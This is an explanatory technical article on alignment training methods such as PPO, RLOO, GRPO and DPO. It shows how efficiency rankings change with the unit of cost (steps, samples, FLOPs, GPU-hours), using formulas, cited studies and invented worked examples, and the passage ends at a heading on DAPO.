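# How the unit of comparison shapes efficiency claims for alignment training methods

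## How alignment training is done and the six units in which its cost is counted

Alignment training comes after pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers use alignment training to change how the model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, which of two passable answers it tends to give, and what it declines to do. In the best-known approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the main model is then trained to produce responses that the second model rates highly. Several other methods do the same job or a related one, and the papers that introduce them often claim that the new method is more efficient than an old one.

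One method is more efficient than another if it reaches the same quality with less of some resource, so an efficiency claim is incomplete without a unit. Researchers can count updates to the model, passes through the data, responses, arithmetic operations, hours, or calls to the model that does the scoring. A method can use less than another by one of these units and more by a different one, because the amount of work in a "step" varies widely between methods.

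### What happens in one training step

The policy is the language model under training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers assemble prompts with good responses already written, and the policy learns to imitate the responses. At each step, the trainer (the program that runs the training) takes a batch of these examples. In the forward pass, it runs the policy over the batch to get the probability of each token in the written responses. In the backward pass, it works back through the network to find how each weight should change to raise those probabilities. It then updates the weights. Only one model is in memory, it generates no text, and no other model scores anything. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts this stage at about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, and about a million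 for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024.

A reward model turns preferences into a number. It is usually a language model with one small extra layer that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It learns from preference labels, each of them a judgement, by a person or an AI judge, that one response is better than another. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

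$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In each training step, the reward model scores both responses of every pair in the batch, and the trainer updates the model's weights to raise this probability. After training, the weights stay frozen, and one reward-model query is one forward pass that scores a finished response.

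In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own responses, called rollouts, and the trainer makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Optimizing a learned score too hard produces responses that the reward model overrates, so RLHF methods usually add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before the run. Some researchers treat that distance as a budget. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes all such training as a three-stage loop of generation, assessment and training. The methods differ mostly in which models take part in assessment and how many of them the trainer updates.

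Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method used in the early RLHF systems, keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic. The critic is another language model that predicts, at every token, how much reward the finished response will earn. In each round, the policy generates a response to each prompt in the batch. The reward model scores every finished response, the reference model provides token probabilities for computing the KL penalty, and the critic makes its predictions. The trainer then computes an advantage $A$ for each token, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. It updates the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely, and updates the critic so that its predictions keep up with the changed policy.

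PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. For each token the trainer takes the ratio $\rho$ of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Once the ratio moves past the limit in the desired direction, the token stops contributing to the gradient. This makes it reasonably safe to update several times on the same rollouts, and Lambert gives one to four updates per batch as common practice. Step counts are therefore ambiguous, since a PPO "step" may mean one round of generation or just one of the updates that follow it.

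REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does without the critic. REINFORCE itself, from 1992, is the plainest method of this family: it raises the probability of a response in proportion to its reward minus some baseline. In RLOO the policy generates $K$ responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} R_j$$

With four responses and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, each good response has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of 2/3, and each bad one has an advantage of −2/3. The policy, the reference model and the reward model stay in memory, but only the policy is trained. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), REINFORCE methods need less memory than PPO because they have no critic. On quality, *Back to Basics* (2024), the paper that brought RLOO to RLHF, reported that even plain REINFORCE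 beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and that RLOO beat both PPO and DPO (described below) on every dataset and model in its tests. However, RLOO needs at least two responses to every prompt, while PPO can work with one, so the extra generation may offset part of the memory savings.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics, also compares responses to the same prompt with each other. Its advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

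$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 give advantages of 1, −1, −1 and 1. The rest of GRPO is close to PPO, including the clipped ratio. Lambert notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because GRPO's advantage depends entirely on comparison within the group. In mathematics and coding, where GRPO is most common, a program checks the answer, so there is no reward model. Many recipes in these fields also drop the KL penalty and with it the reference model. A GRPO run may therefore hold three large models in memory (the policy, the reward model and the reference model) or only the policy.

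Direct preference optimization (DPO) involves no generation during training. It trains the policy on a fixed dataset of preference pairs. Let $d(y)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to a response $y$, minus the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives to it. The loss for one pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_c) - d(y_r)\,]\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. Each step makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against where the reference model stood. The formula comes from solving the same problem as RLHF, reward minus KL penalty, with the reward written in terms of the policy, so no separate reward model is necessary. Two models sit in memory. Because the reference model never changes, the trainer can also compute its probabilities once, store them and unload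 it, which by Lambert's account halves peak memory. The generating and judging still had to happen, of course. Somebody did it when they built the dataset.

### The six units and what they leave out

The problem with choosing a single unit predates most of these methods. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same three model architectures compare differently depending on the unit used. A standard Transformer passes text through a stack of layers that each have their own parameters. A Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so it has few parameters but does a lot of computation. A Switch Transformer has many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it has many parameters but does little computation per token. When quality is plotted against parameter count, the Universal Transformer is close to the best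 available and the Switch Transformer falls below the standard Transformer. When quality is plotted against arithmetic or speed, the Switch Transformer does very well for the computation and time it uses, while the Universal Transformer needs a lot of both to reach its quality.

Their experiments on image classifiers show that models needing almost the same amount of arithmetic can run at different speeds. A narrow model with 48 layers needs 4.43 billion operations per image, and a wide one with 12 layers needs 4.44 billion. The 48-layer model is more accurate, at 61.8% against 58.3%, but it takes 0.64 milliseconds per image against 0.35, because its layers have to run one after another while a wide layer can do much of its work in parallel.

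A parameter count is misleading because one parameter can take part in a single operation per token or in dozens. The optimizer step, one update of the policy's weights, is the equivalent unit in alignment training. A step count leaves out the number of prompts in each step, the number and length of the responses, and all the work of the auxiliary models. The count is also easy to inflate or shrink. Dehghani and colleagues point to optimizers that wrap several inner steps inside each outer one. In PPO, a trainer that splits a batch of rollouts into four parts and updates on each takes four steps instead of one, with no new responses and practically no extra arithmetic.

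An epoch is one pass through the training prompts or preference pairs. It is an adequate unit for DPO on a given dataset, since every epoch covers the same pairs. For methods that generate responses during training, an epoch fixes only the prompts, so an epoch at 16 samples per prompt involves four times as many responses as an epoch at 4. Epochs over datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

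Samples are the responses used for training. A sample count should specify whether the responses were newly generated, reused, or taken from a fixed dataset. A new response takes compute to generate and to train on, while reusing it for a second update takes only the training compute. A response from a fixed dataset also took resources to produce, but earlier and perhaps by someone else. The sample count also leaves out length, which has become a large omission because answers to hard reasoning problems can run, Lambert writes, from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens.

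FLOPs, the total number of floating-point operations in a run, reflect length and every model involved. They do not depend on the machine, so they are the natural unit for comparisons between papers. They omit data movement in memory, communication between chips and idle time, so a method that uses fewer FLOPs can still take longer. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) reports measurements on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Splitting its weight matrices into smaller factors cut the FLOPs considerably but made it slower. Removing its normalisation layers made it much faster, though the FLOPs were almost unchanged.

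Generation widens this gap because each new token depends on the one before. A response of 4,000 tokens takes roughly 4,000 forward passes in sequence, whereas training processes the same 4,000 tokens together. Besta and colleagues therefore distinguish work, the total number of operations, from depth, the longest chain of operations that must happen in order. PPO and GRPO have the same generation depth, even though PPO does more work. DPO has no generation depth in its training loop.

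*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that a PPO step on eight A100 GPUs took a median of 582 seconds over 300 steps. By the paper's accounting, the passes after generation use eight times as many FLOPs as generation, if generation is counted at the standard rate for a forward pass. Generation is therefore about a ninth of the arithmetic. The later passes took about 390 seconds: 160 for updating the policy, 151 for updating the critic and about 80 for two forward passes. That leaves about 190 seconds, a third of the step, for generation and overheads.

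Wall-clock time is the elapsed time from the start of a run to its end on stated hardware. It includes the delays that FLOPs omit and measures how long a developer has to wait. But it also depends on the chips, the software and the skill of whoever set them up, and Bartoldson and colleagues call comparing it across papers "dubious at best". A faster generation engine, or a scheduler that starts scoring finished responses while longer ones are still being generated, shortens the time without reducing the number of operations.

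Elapsed time also leaves out how many machines were busy, so many papers report GPU-hours, the hours multiplied by the number of GPUs. The two units can give very different comparisons. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, an open reasoning model, Lambert quotes an SFT stage that tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours on 256 GPUs each, and a later reinforcement learning run of 21 days on 224 GPUs. The reinforcement learning run took 14 times as long but used about three times as many GPU-hours, roughly 113,000 against 37,000.

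Reward-model queries count how often the reward model scores a response. The unit is useful when scoring takes most of the compute, for instance when a very large model acts as judge. It excludes generation, the policy's own training and the preference labels used to train the reward model. It also cannot be used to rank methods that make no queries during the run, such as DPO and GRPO with a program checking the answers, because their counts are all zero.

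None of the six counts includes work done before the run unless the researcher adds it. The PPO measurements above come from a paper about a variant that freezes an already trained critic and derives the reward from it, so training needs neither labels nor critic updates. A 300-step run of this variant took 281 GPU-hours, compared with 388 for PPO. Obtaining the critic had taken 939 GPU-hours, including validation, so at a saving of 107 GPU-hours per run, the variant uses less compute overall only from the ninth run onward. However, the same earlier training also produced the policy that both methods started from, so one could reasonably attribute only part of the 939 GPU-hours to the critic. DPO raises the same question about how much of the work of building its preference dataset to count.

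### Converting one unit into another

For methods that generate during training, and where each batch of rollouts serves one update,

$$\text{rollouts} = \text{steps} \times \text{prompts per step} \times \text{samples per prompt}$$

If the trainer makes several updates per batch, the number of steps in this formula must be the number of batches. The number of epochs is the number of steps times the prompts per step, divided by the number of prompts in the dataset. When a reward model scores each rollout once, the number of queries equals the number of rollouts.

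We can approximate FLOPs from the numbers of parameters and tokens. A forward pass takes about $2N$ FLOPs per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, $4N$, so training takes about $6N$ per token. SFT takes about $6N$ times the number of tokens in the dataset times the number of epochs. Generating a rollout adds another $2N$ per token.

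A run in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows how training steps convert to rollouts, tokens and FLOPs. Its reinforcement learning stage had 50 steps with 128 prompts each and 8 rollouts per prompt, or 51,200 rollouts. At an average of 4,200 tokens per rollout, that is 215 million tokens. At $8N$ FLOPs per token, with a model of about 7 billion parameters, the stage took $1.20 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. The SFT stage before it made three passes over 46,000 examples of similar length and took $2.43 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, twice as much, although it used less compute per token.

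The $2N$ rule leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, and this computation grows with the length of the text. In Besta and colleagues' fuller formula, for a model 4,096 units wide with feed-forward layers four times that width, attention adds about 2% to the rest of a layer's arithmetic at 1,000 tokens and about two thirds at 32,768. The rule therefore underestimates the computation needed by a method that produces much longer responses than its rival.

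A larger source of disagreement is which passes a paper decides to count. For GRPO the published figures run from $8N$ to $12N$ per token:

- *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up generation ($2N$), a forward pass of the reference model ($2N$) and the policy update ($6N$) to get $10N$, or $8N$ without a reference model.
- *Neural Thickets* (2026) also arrives at $8N$, but by including the reference model and having no separate term for generation.
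- *sGPO* (2026) itemises $10N$, remarks that overheads raise the effective cost, and works with $12N$.

Two papers can thus report compute figures that differ by half for an identical run, and $8N$ can mean different things in different papers. All of these accounts come from work on reasoning tasks, where a program checks the answers with negligible compute. For training on human preferences, the count must also include the reward model's forward pass, which adds $2N$ if the reward model is as large as the policy. The following table includes this pass and assumes that every model has $N$ parameters, that the trainer passes over each batch once, and that prompt and response tokens take the same compute.

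| Method | Models in memory | Generated in a step | Scored in a step | Updated | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | policy | nothing | nothing | policy | $6N$ |
| PPO | policy, reference model, reward model, critic | one or more responses per prompt | each response by the reward model, each token by the critic | policy, critic | $20N$ |
| RLOO | policy, reference model, reward model | at least two responses per prompt | each response by the reward model | policy | $12N$ |
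| GRPO with a reward model | policy, reference model, reward model | a group of responses per prompt | each response by the reward model | policy | $12N$ |
| DPO | policy, reference model (or its stored probabilities) | nothing | nothing | policy | $8N$ |

The whole difference between PPO and GRPO comes from the critic, which adds $2N$ for its predictions and $6N$ for its update. Generation is a small part of the total throughout. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) estimates that a GRPO run with 32 rollouts per prompt uses 0.349 × $10^{18}$ FLOPs for generation, about a quarter of the total, and 1.072 × $10^{18}$ for the updates. The paper describes these as normalised estimates, not hardware measurements, and the same caution applies to any figure built from the $2N$ rule.

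### When a change of unit reverses the ranking

Methods can be compared by cost to target, which is how much cost each one incurs before it first reaches a chosen score, or by their final scores when all are given the same budget. On a plot of score against cost, the first is a horizontal comparison of the curves at a chosen score, and the second is a vertical comparison at a chosen cost. If the curves cross, which method looks better depends on the score or budget chosen.

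The quality curves of two training methods cross often enough to worry about. Dehghani and colleagues warn that a method that reaches one quality level twice as fast as another may reach a slightly higher level later than the other, or never. In an image classification example they reproduce, a short training schedule that cut the learning rate early led at first but ended with significantly lower quality than a long schedule. They therefore reject claims of the form "almost as good at a fraction of the cost", because the slower method might have done just as well at that cost if tuned for speed. Bartoldson and colleagues define a speedup as a pair of numbers, the ratio of the old training time to the new and the relative change in quality. The new recipe is strictly better only if it reduces training time without reducing quality.

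Changing the unit stretches each method's curve sideways by its own factor, the cost of one of its steps. That gives a simple condition for when a ranking by steps survives. Suppose method A reaches the target after $s_A$ steps and method B after $s_B$ steps, and that in some unit their steps cost $c_A$ and $c_B$ on average. Total cost is the number of steps times the average cost of a step, so A is cheaper if $s_A c_A < s_B c_B$, which is the same as

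$$\frac{c_A}{c_B} < \frac{s_B}{s_A}$$

The right-hand side is A's advantage in steps, and only the left-hand side depends on the unit. If a paper shows that A needs a third as many steps as B, then A uses less in total in exactly those units where each of its steps uses less than three times as much as each of B's. Anything a method uses before its first step must be added to its total, and comparing the two sides is then no longer enough to tell which method uses less.

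In an invented example, both methods use 128 prompts per step. Method A reaches the target in 100 steps with 16 samples per prompt, at 60 seconds a step. Method B needs 300 steps with 4 samples per prompt, at 30 seconds a step. The threshold $s_B/s_A$ is 3. For the remaining units, let the dataset have 12,800 prompts, the policy 7 billion parameters and each response 1,000 tokens, at $12N$ FLOPs per token.

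| Unit (invented figures) | A | B | $c_A/c_B$ | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | 100 | 300 | 1 | A |
| Epochs | 1 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Wall-clock time | 100 minutes | 150 minutes | 2 | A |
| Newly generated samples | 204,800 | 153,600 | 4 | B |
| Reward-model queries | 204,800 | 153,600 | 4 | B |
| FLOPs | $1.72 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.29 \times 10^{19}$ | 4 | B |

A's steps involve four times as many responses as B's but take only twice as long. This is plausible, because GPUs can generate many responses in parallel and a small batch may leave them partly idle. This is also why A takes less total time than B but uses more samples. Depending on which method they prefer, an author could truthfully write that A is "three times more efficient" or that it wastes a third more samples.

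Small changes to the set-up can change which method wins on a given unit. If A's step took more than 90 seconds, B would win on time as well. If A's responses averaged fewer than 750 tokens while B's stayed at 1,000, A would use fewer FLOPs than B but still more samples. And if A needed 16 GPUs to reach its 60 seconds while B used 8, A would finish first but use more GPU-hours, about 27 against 20.

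In real comparisons, too, the ranking of methods depends on the unit. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the resources used to train a model of about 3 billion parameters with GRPO and with evolution strategies, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well, without any backward pass. Both runs had 300 iterations, so the threshold is 1. Evolution strategies drew 300 rollouts per iteration and GRPO drew 64, for totals of 90,000 and 19,200. Evolution strategies therefore used 4.69 times as many rollouts, but GRPO used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many FLOPs, because each of its tokens took $10N$ FLOPs against $2N$ and its rollouts were longer.

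The factor depends on whether the trainer computes the old policy's probabilities in a separate forward pass. If it does, GRPO uses $12N$ FLOPs per token and the gap grows to roughly one and a half times. Both figures compare runs of equal length, so they do not show which method reaches a given level of safety more efficiently. Wall-clock time might have resolved the conflict between the rollout and FLOP comparisons. The GRPO run logged 5.71 hours of step time, but the program for evolution strategies only printed its timings to the screen, and nobody saved them.

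## Few or many samples per prompt in reinforcement learning

RLOO and GRPO learn by comparing several responses to the same prompt, so each run requires choosing how many to generate. Raising the number from 5 to 64 doesn't change the number of optimizer steps, but it multiplies the rollouts, and nearly all the arithmetic, by almost 13. Everything else about the run can stay the same, so this choice cleanly tests how much a ranking depends on the unit of comparison.

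### Five rollouts against sixty-four

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a 1-billion-parameter model in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, a study of how early in pretraining reinforcement learning starts to work. A barely trained model has little to learn from because it gets most questions wrong. The natural remedy is to generate more attempts at each question.

They took questions in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, and had the model attempt each one 64 times. They put questions with at least 16 correct attempts in an easy pool and those with at most 8 in a hard pool, then took 10,000 questions from each pool to make two training sets. On each set they trained the model with GRPO, once with 5 rollouts per prompt and once with 64, until accuracy on validation questions stopped rising. A program checked the answers, so there was no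 reward model. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight is.

Pass@1 rose much faster with 64 rollouts than with 5 when plotted against the number of training examples. When plotted against FLOPs, results were better with 5 rollouts for much of training, most clearly on pass@8 after training on the hard questions. Both settings ended at similar accuracy. Bansal and colleagues describe the advantage of 64 rollouts as "sample efficiency", counting each prompt as a sample. If each newly generated response is counted instead, the comparison looks like the one in FLOPs.

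The reason is that every pass in GRPO runs over the rollouts, so if responses are of similar length, a step with 64 rollouts per prompt takes about 12.8 times (64/5) as many FLOPs as a step with 5. By the reversal condition, 64 rollouts then use less compute only if they reach the target in under 8% of the steps. If the run with 5 needs 200 steps, the run with 64 must reach the target in at most 15.

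Larger groups do make each step better, but usually by much less than that. When all responses in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ rollouts contains both outcomes is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If the policy solves a problem half the time, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect responses is 94% with 5 responses and almost 100% with 64. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, the chance is 23% with 5 and 96% with 64. Sampling 12.8 times as many responses per prompt therefore yields only 7% more useful prompts in the easier case and a little over four times as many in the harder one.

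This can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, 64 rollouts should come closest to justifying their extra compute on hard questions, where small groups are most often wasted, but Bansal and colleagues found that 5 rollouts had their biggest advantage on those questions. The number of updates probably matters more. For the same FLOPs, the run with 5 rollouts makes 12.8 times as many updates, and each improvement in the policy makes later groups more informative.

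It is less clear whether 64 rollouts ever catch up in FLOPs. According to the paper's text, the gap narrows as training approaches $10^6$ FLOPs and 64 rollouts eventually match or surpass 5, but the figure's caption describes fewer rollouts as more FLOP-efficient at convergence. A companion post from February, also titled *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), limits the catching up to "some regimes".

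The figure of $10^6$ cannot be a raw count either. One forward pass of a 1-billion-parameter model takes about $2 \times 10^9$ FLOPs per token, so $10^6$ FLOPs would cover less than a thousandth of a token. The text gives no larger unit, but a rough estimate points to teraFLOPs ($10^{12}$). The paper lists 512 prompts per step for its grade-school runs. Assuming 200 tokens per response and 10 FLOPs per parameter per token, a step takes about $6.6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs with 64 rollouts and $5.1 \times 10^{15}$ with 5. A total of $10^{18}$ FLOPs is then enough for 15 steps with 64 rollouts or 195 steps with 5. Those 195 steps make ten passes through the 10,000 questions, matching the number of epochs the paper lists. If the unit were petaFLOPs, the same axis would cover nearly 800 epochs with 64 rollouts and about 10,000 with 5. The missing unit doesn't affect the ranking, since it rescales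 both curves equally, but without it readers can't tell from the text at what compute budget the curves meet.

### The best number rises with the budget

With only two settings, one can't see how the best number of rollouts changes as a run gets longer. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on that question. They define the budget $C$ as the total number of rollouts,

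$$C = \text{problems per step} \times \text{rollouts per problem} \times \text{steps}$$

and they chose rollouts over tokens because nobody knows before a run how long the responses will become. Most of their experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with checked answers. The easy set had 6,000 problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, and the hard set had 5,000 that it solved at most about 6% of the time. They tried between 8 and 2,048 rollouts per problem and recorded which setting had the highest validation reward at each budget.

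Small groups improved fastest at first and then levelled off, and larger groups overtook them as the budget grew. With 32 problems per step on the easy set, the best number of rollouts per problem rose to 512, and going up to 2,048 brought no further gain. On the hard set, the best number stopped rising earlier, and 512 rollouts per problem ended with a lower reward than smaller groups. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that large groups spend most of their rollouts on problems the model still can't solve, whereas small groups allow more frequent updates on the problems where it is making progress.

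The ranking of small and large groups therefore reverses even when the unit stays the same. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 5 rollouts led early and the gap then narrowed, which fits this pattern. Two of their other findings fit less well. Both settings ended at similar accuracy, while Cheng and colleagues saw small groups level off lower. And on hard problems, Cheng and colleagues needed larger groups to raise the chance that at least one of four answers is correct, whereas Bansal and colleagues found 5 rollouts especially efficient on a very similar measure, pass@8.

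The learning rate may account for part of the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues kept all other settings constant, so both runs had the same learning rate. Cheng and colleagues got better results at large batch sizes when they raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Under that rule, the run with 64 rollouts should have had a learning rate about 3.6 times that of the run with 5, so some of its deficit in FLOPs may be due to a lack of tuning.

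More rollouts also give GRPO a more accurate group average to compare each response with, but the added accuracy seems to matter little. In one test, Cheng and colleagues generated 256 rollouts per problem, computed the advantages from all of them, and trained on a random 64. This worked about as well as generating only 64, and worse than training on all 256. They attribute most of the gain from more rollouts to wider exploration. They also point to interference between problems, where an update that helps with one problem undoes progress on another. At equal budgets, larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across the problems.

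The best number of samples per prompt also depends on the amount of training data. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best number stopped rising at 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

When the budget was converted into tokens, the best number of rollouts followed almost the same curve. The curve was slightly shallower because the policies trained with the most compute also wrote longer responses. The best number would probably be larger if the budget were measured in wall-clock time than in either unit, since a cluster can generate the rollouts of one step in parallel but must run the steps in sequence.

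### Why theory recommends a single rollout

Two theoretical analyses recommend only one rollout per prompt. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, consider training on human preferences with a learned reward model. They ask how far the average score on a finite sample can be from the policy's true average. With $m$ prompts and $n$ rollouts for each, the sampling part of their upper bound is proportional to

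$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

The first term comes from sampling only some of the possible prompts, and the second from sampling only some of the possible responses. Suppose every rollout uses the same amount of compute and the budget allows $C$ rollouts, so $m = C/n$. The sum becomes $\sqrt{n/C} + \sqrt{1/C}$. The first term grows with $n$ and the second no longer depends on it, so the bound is lowest at $n = 1$. This is because a response to a new prompt reduces the uncertainty about both prompts and responses, while a second response to an old prompt reduces only the uncertainty about responses.

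Rollouts don't quite all cost the same, because the model has to process a prompt once before it can generate anything, and further responses to that prompt reuse the work. If processing a prompt costs $c_p$ and generating a response costs $c_r$, the budget is $m(c_p + n c_r)$ and the best number becomes

$$n^* = \max\left\{1, \left(\frac{c_p}{c_r}\right)^{2/3}\right\}$$

Four rollouts are justified when a prompt takes eight times as much compute as a response, as might be the case for a long document with a one-line summary. Justifying 64 rollouts would require a ratio of 512. In mathematics, a short question leads to thousands of generated tokens, so the ratio is far below 1 and again only a single rollout is justified. Using a reward model lowers the justified number of rollouts further, since it has to score every response.

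Tang and colleagues also derive a less conservative version, in which the optimal number of rollouts per prompt rises with the ratio of score variance between responses to the same prompt to score variance between prompts.

These results concern how accurately one can estimate a fixed policy's performance, not how quickly a policy improves in training. RLOO and GRPO also both need more than one rollout per prompt.

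Cheng and colleagues did analyse training, in the simplest possible case of a single problem. After $t$ steps with $n$ rollouts each, the remaining gap to the best possible policy is of the order of

$$\frac{a}{nt} + \frac{b}{t}$$

where $a$ reflects the noise in the updates and $b$ does not depend on it. With a fixed budget $nt$, the first term is constant and the second shrinks as the number of steps grows, so the best plan is one rollout and as many steps as possible. Their own experiments contradict this. They blame interference, which can't arise when there is only one problem. I would not set either derivation against the measured optimum, then, but they do show that a preference for large groups has to come from something the formulas leave out.

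### Speed and ceiling

When one setting leads early and another late, a single efficiency figure can't describe both. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate how fast a method improves from how far it can go. They fit each run with an S-shaped curve for the share of validation problems solved after compute $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

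$R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers measured $C$ in GPU-hours and used more than 400,000, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

An invented example shows how two such curves cross. Both methods start at 0.30. Method X has a ceiling of 0.55, with $B = 2$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 1,000 GPU-hours. Method Y has a ceiling of 0.61, with $B = 1.5$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 2,500 GPU-hours.

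| Comparison (invented figures) | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 2,000 GPU-hours | 0.50 | 0.43 | X |
| Score after 8,000 GPU-hours | 0.55 | 0.56 | Y |
| GPU-hours to reach 0.50 | 2,000 | 3,700 | X |
| GPU-hours to reach 0.57 | never | 8,900 | Y |

The curves meet shortly before 6,000 GPU-hours. A comparison that stopped at 4,000 would correctly show that X reaches a score of 0.50 with little more than half the compute, but this result would be a poor guide for planning a long run.

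Khatri and colleagues found such crossings in practice. Increasing the maximum response length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and the run with longer responses eventually overtook the other. Small batches also looked better at first and then fell behind larger ones. Other choices mostly affected speed. In their final recipe, called ScaleRL, replacing the loss function with the one from DAPO (described below) barely changed the ceiling but lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77.

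The formula also shows how a change of unit affects its parameters. If every step uses the same amount of the new unit, the conversion multiplies $C$ by a constant, which shifts $C_{\text{mid}}$ but leaves the ceiling $A$ and the steepness $B$ unchanged. If later steps use more of the new unit, for instance because responses get longer, the steepness changes too, as it did when Cheng and colleagues switched from rollouts to tokens. The ceiling is the same in every unit, so a claim that one method reaches a higher ceiling doesn't need to specify a unit, although a claim that it is faster does.

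However, ceilings are hard to measure. Three identical ScaleRL runs gave Khatri and colleagues an error margin of 0.02 for $A$, so a smaller difference between two methods' ceilings means little. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the budget of most runs. A ceiling estimated from a short run is therefore an extrapolation. In the paper's experiments, a logarithmic curve with no ceiling fitted the observed range as well as the S-shaped one, and extrapolation in mathematics was reliable up to about twice the compute already used. Khatri and colleagues tested their own extrapolations over a similar range, for example from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

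Khatri and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32, reducing the number of prompts to keep the total responses per step constant, and the fitted curves barely changed. This need not contradict Cheng and colleagues, because the two sets of experiments cover different ranges. A fourfold change at a moderate batch size is small compared with a change from 8 to 512, and Khatri and colleagues expect clearer differences at batches of 2,000 or more. Cheng and colleagues also fixed the total, at 8,192 responses per step. Under that constraint, on easy problems, more rollouts per problem worked better in long runs and more problems per step worked better in short ones. There was no regular pattern on hard problems.

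### RLOO against RAFT

In an older comparison, from 2024, the ranking of methods stays the same when the unit of comparison changes. *Back to Basics* compared RLOO with RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) for training on human preferences, with a reward model scoring the responses. RAFT generates several responses to each prompt and trains the policy to imitate only the highest-scoring one, while RLOO trains on all of them, including the bad ones.

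The paper first plots reward against training steps, with 2 or 4 responses per prompt. RLOO led at both settings, and with 2 responses it matched or beat RAFT with 4. RLOO also led when the paper plotted reward against the number of responses generated. Its final win rates were higher too, with GPT-4 standing in for human judges. Averaged over three combinations of model and dataset, RLOO won 61.3% of comparisons with 2 responses and 61.9% with 4, while RAFT won 56.1% and 59.5%. Doubling the number of responses added 3.4 points for RAFT and 0.6 for RLOO.

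The second plot was unlikely to reverse the ranking. When both methods generate the same number of responses per prompt, they also generate the same number per step, so changing the unit from steps to responses stretches both curves equally. The change could affect only comparisons between 2 and 4 responses per prompt, and those favoured RLOO even more, because it had matched RAFT with half as many responses.

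Measuring in FLOPs favors RLOO less, and the paper does not plot this comparison. RAFT updates the policy on only one response per prompt, so each step takes less compute. With 4 responses of equal length, and with each model the size of the policy, RLOO takes $4 \times 12N = 48N$ FLOPs per token position. RAFT also has to generate and score all four and run them through the reference model, since its ranking included the KL penalty. This takes $4 \times 6N$, and the single update adds $6N$, for a total of $30N$. RLOO therefore takes 1.6 times as many FLOPs per step, so it reaches the same reward with fewer FLOPs only if RAFT needs more than 1.6 times as many steps. However, RLOO with 2 responses takes only $24N$ and does at least as well per step as RAFT with 4, so it needs fewer FLOPs than that version of RAFT to reach the same reward.

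### The rollouts that DAPO discards

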